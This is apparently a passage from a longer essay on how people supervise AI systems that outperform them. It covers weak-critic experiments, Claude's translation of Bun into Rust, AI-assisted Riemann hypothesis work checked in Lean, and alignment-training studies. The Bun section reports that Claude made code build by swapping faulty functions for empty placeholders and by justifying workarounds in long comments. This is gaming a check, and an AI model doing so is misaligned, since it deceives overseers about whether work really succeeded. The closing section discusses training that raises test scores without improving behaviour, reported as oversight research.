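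In Google's experiment and in Elasky and colleagues', the critic was as capable as the agent. A less expert principal more often has a vague objection to work she couldn't have done herself. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether such objections lead to correction. A strong model answered a question, a weaker one criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it. The critic could suggest that a condition was missing or that the reasoning seemed incomplete, without having to solve the problem or locate the exact mistake.

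The strong model's answers improved on all three kinds of task. Accuracy rose from 61.6 to 72.1 percent on a test of following instructions, from 50.5 to 52.0 percent on graduate-level science questions, and from 71.7 to 75.0 percent on competition mathematics. In mathematics, the strong model solved two more of the 60 problems, although the critic could solve only 40 percent of them itself.

The experiment doesn't include a model that revises its answer without a critique, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try. The second try probably explains most of the improvement on the instruction-following test. With 16 attempts at each task, at least one was right 77.8 percent of the time without critiques and 90.8 percent of the time with them. The figure was still 88.0 percent when the researchers reused critiques that had previously led the model to change a right answer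 to a wrong one.

On the science questions, by contrast, the quality of the critiques mattered. The corresponding figures were 83.8 percent without critiques, 90.4 percent with them and 83.3 percent with the harmful critiques. A weak critic can therefore help a stronger model with hard questions, but bad critiques can cancel the benefit of a second try.

Jin and colleagues then tried to make the improvement last without the critique. They trained the strong model to make the same word-by-word predictions without the critique as it had made with it. With no critic present, average accuracy in following instructions rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent. In science, average accuracy rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7, but fell to 39.3 by the end of training.

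The result also depended on an answer key, which the researchers used to keep only the weak critic's critiques that led to a correct revised answer. A principal without the key would have to train the model on the misleading critiques as well.

Intervening usefully in another model's reasoning also seems to be a different skill from solving problems. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model and one more than twice its size take turns continuing each other's reasoning, and the larger model then gave the answer. The larger model solved 96.9 percent of a set of mathematics problems alone, but 93.0 percent when it took turns with the small one. The score fell further, to 89.8 percent, when the researchers first trained the small model to solve problems better on its own.

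Training the small model specifically to help a partner worked better. It was rewarded whenever a frozen copy of itself reached the right answer after the two had reasoned together. With its help, the larger model scored 96.1 percent in mathematics, about the same as alone. On logic questions it scored 82.8 percent, compared with 81.2 alone, a gain of only two questions out of 128.

A larger helper, trained in the same way on visual puzzles, raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6, a much bigger model from another company, by 11.5 points. Part of this gain may have come from the procedure, which made Kimi stop reasoning and give an answer. Without the helper, Kimi had to do this unprompted. The training again relied on correct answers, and Kimi itself never changed, so it would lose the gain without the helper.

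## AI systems at work under people they outperform

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers had an answer key, but at work people now give AI systems problems that nobody has solved. The person in charge can still choose the problem, steer the work, reject poor attempts, correct specific faults and check the result. Several people who supervised AI systems in 2026 have described what they contributed.

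### Translating a program in eleven days

Bun is a program for running and testing JavaScript code. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself in Zig, a language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude, up to 64 at a time, translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

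Sumner contributed in all five ways:

- *Choosing the problem.* He decided to move Bun to Rust instead of continuing to fix crashes one at a time.
- *Steering.* He chose to translate everything at once and keep the original structure. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.
- *Rejecting.* When he asked Claude to make the code build without errors, it replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours.
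- *Correcting.* He mostly changed the instructions and let Claude fix the code. When the copies began disrupting one another's work, for example, he had the instructions ban the commands responsible.
- *Checking.* He relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks, and confirmed that they were really running. He also read much of the code alongside the original.

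Other copies of Claude did most of the reviewing. For each copy that wrote code, at least two more looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner checked that they were catching real differences between the Zig and Rust code.

Sumner's rule about workarounds kept working for the rest of the project without further effort from him, so the combination of model and instructions improved. But none of this changed the model itself, and a copy of Claude working elsewhere without the rule would presumably make the same mistake.

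Sumner, who had built Bun, was also an expert principal, and Claude's clearest advantage over him was speed. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has some reason to present the project favorably.

### What the tests missed

A test suite lets a principal check more work than she could read. Sumner could use Bun's old tests on the new Rust code because they test what Bun does, whatever language it is written in. The Rust version passed all of them before he adopted it, but he lists 19 faults that the translation introduced. The team has since fixed them all.

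In one case, Claude left a temporary value of 64 where the original code allowed up to 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Another fault came from a line that both checked an assumption and did necessary work. Zig runs such lines in the finished program, but Rust removes them, so the feature worked in testing but broke in the version users received.

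An improvement could also fail the tests. One test required Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version failed this test because it needed less memory and read the file successfully.

Passing the tests therefore meant that the new Bun behaved like the old one in the situations the tests covered. The old version had at least 128 bugs that the new one fixes.

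### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, but had raised a bound on a related problem from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. The resulting paper (Claude, 2026) credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and describes the argument and its verification as Claude's own. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the people involved offered little more than encouragement, and 650 of Claude's ideas failed.

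Sumner is a software engineer, so this case comes closest to showing what a lay principal can do. He chose the problem and encouraged Claude to continue, but others had to assess the result. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the work, and another employee helped Claude write a version that a computer could check.

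Alpöge went on to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself with Claude, and released the proof on November 20. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had directed their joint effort toward combining two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified "toy" setting. He then found the right analogous situation for the real problem, after which, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

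Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed to the proof, which uses a chain of mathematical constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to $X$, it proposed a length of $\sqrt{X}$, so a sum up to one million would need a chain of one thousand. He expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

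Alpöge mainly steered Claude, which required expert knowledge of number theory. A principal who couldn't tell which situation resembled the toy setting could not have given the same guidance. The collaboration produced a proof but did not change Claude's weights.

### What Lean checked, and what it could not

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct after one day.

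They confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right, that the code built without errors, that it proved exactly this statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checks used an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered. As with the matrix test, the principal doesn't have to trust whoever did the work.

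She does need to know that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. Someone who didn't know this could ask for a theorem about ordinary subtraction and get a valid proof of a different statement.

This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted a statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Alpöge therefore couldn't tailor the statement to his proof, as the German site KIberblick points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). A principal with a new problem would have no such statement and would need an expert to write or review one.

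Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further check on university computers. Although he used Claude to run it, the checking programs determined the result, and he published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the check.

Confirming the proof was much quicker than understanding it. Two days after the proof's release, KIberblick wrote that nobody yet understood it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, but it reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines. This version also passed the checks and leaves mathematicians much less to work through.

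### An algorithm that its authors did not invent

Suppose a company wants to connect a thousand towns by cable. The cheapest set of links that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists already had a method for finding it in time proportional to the number of possible links, but that method relies on random choices. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an equally fast method that makes no random choices, solving a problem that had been open for decades.

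In his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their description of how they did it. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the work themselves. By this account they barely steered the model, and their checking and editing did not improve the model itself.

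Their checking still required expertise. A layperson could run the algorithm on many networks and time it, but no number of trials would prove that it is always fast. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cites their result and addresses a related problem. OpenAI's models helped develop some of its proofs, and Lean files accompany its main results, giving readers another way to check them.

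People can also contribute more of the ideas. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of who did what. Before using AI, its author had a proof only for networks in which every pair of points is linked. GPT-6 Astra extended it to networks in general, using the same two-part structure. The author also suggested basing a second algorithm on a colleague's method, and the model quickly worked out one part of the algorithm and understood the main remaining obstacle. This division of labor is closer to Alpöge's, with a person supplying the direction and the model taking the work further.

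### Papers whose authors may not understand them

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI tools, which it says make it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field, or why anyone wanted a solution. It predicts that people who solve problems this way would mostly be unable to answer questions about their results or suggest what to study next.

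Authors may now submit at most five papers each, under their own names, and the papers are public. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and to disclose substantive use of AI. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

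STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. Its public list shows 1,665. The increase doesn't show how many authors fail to understand their papers, since authors who do understand them can also write faster with AI. But the program committee of 99 specialists took the problem seriously enough to require a test of understanding separate from the proof.

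The video is an imperfect test of understanding because reviewers can't question a recording. Like Goldman's well-coached witness, an author could rehearse an explanation without being able to answer an objection. A principal needs to understand even correct work so that she can guide the work that follows. Alpöge, for example, could direct Claude toward a promising approach because he understood the earlier results.

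### Did the people make a difference?

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He points to Alpöge's months of guidance and quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI mathematics, who credits Alpöge with making the right choices at the right time. This is plausible, but nobody has reported giving the same model the same problem without Alpöge.

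The nearest thing to a comparison is Sumner's attempt in August, when Claude failed to prove the hypothesis with little expert guidance. But that attempt came before the October 6 OpenAI result that begins Alpöge's timeline of the discovery, and Claude may have improved in the meantime. The difference in outcomes therefore can't be credited to Alpöge's expertise alone.

People are also much more likely to write about projects that succeed. We don't know how many others set an AI to work on a famous problem and got nothing, or accepted a wrong answer in a field that has no proof checker. So we know that people can get correct work from systems that outperform them, but not how often they do. Most of these people were also experts, so we may learn little from their results about what a patient or a lay board could achieve.

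### Changing how a model behaves

Developers can change the model itself, and they have tried to improve its conduct as well as its skill. A less expert principal may be able to help more with conduct than with skill, since she still knows her own preferences.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic describe experiments on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested it in fictional dilemmas of its own. Its misbehavior on one of these tests fell to about zero, even though advising someone else is a very different task. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why.

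Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful, because it improved the model's score on that test but not its behavior in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the model's behavior had improved more generally.

Anthropic's later assessment was more pessimistic. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote about the priorities of its interpretability team and said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The team, which studies what happens inside AI models, had found that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, since some methods can generalize well even if many don't.

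Such training can produce lasting improvement, but developers have no tool that checks conduct the way Lean checks proofs. They can test a model in only some of the situations it will meet, and good behavior in those may not carry over to the rest.
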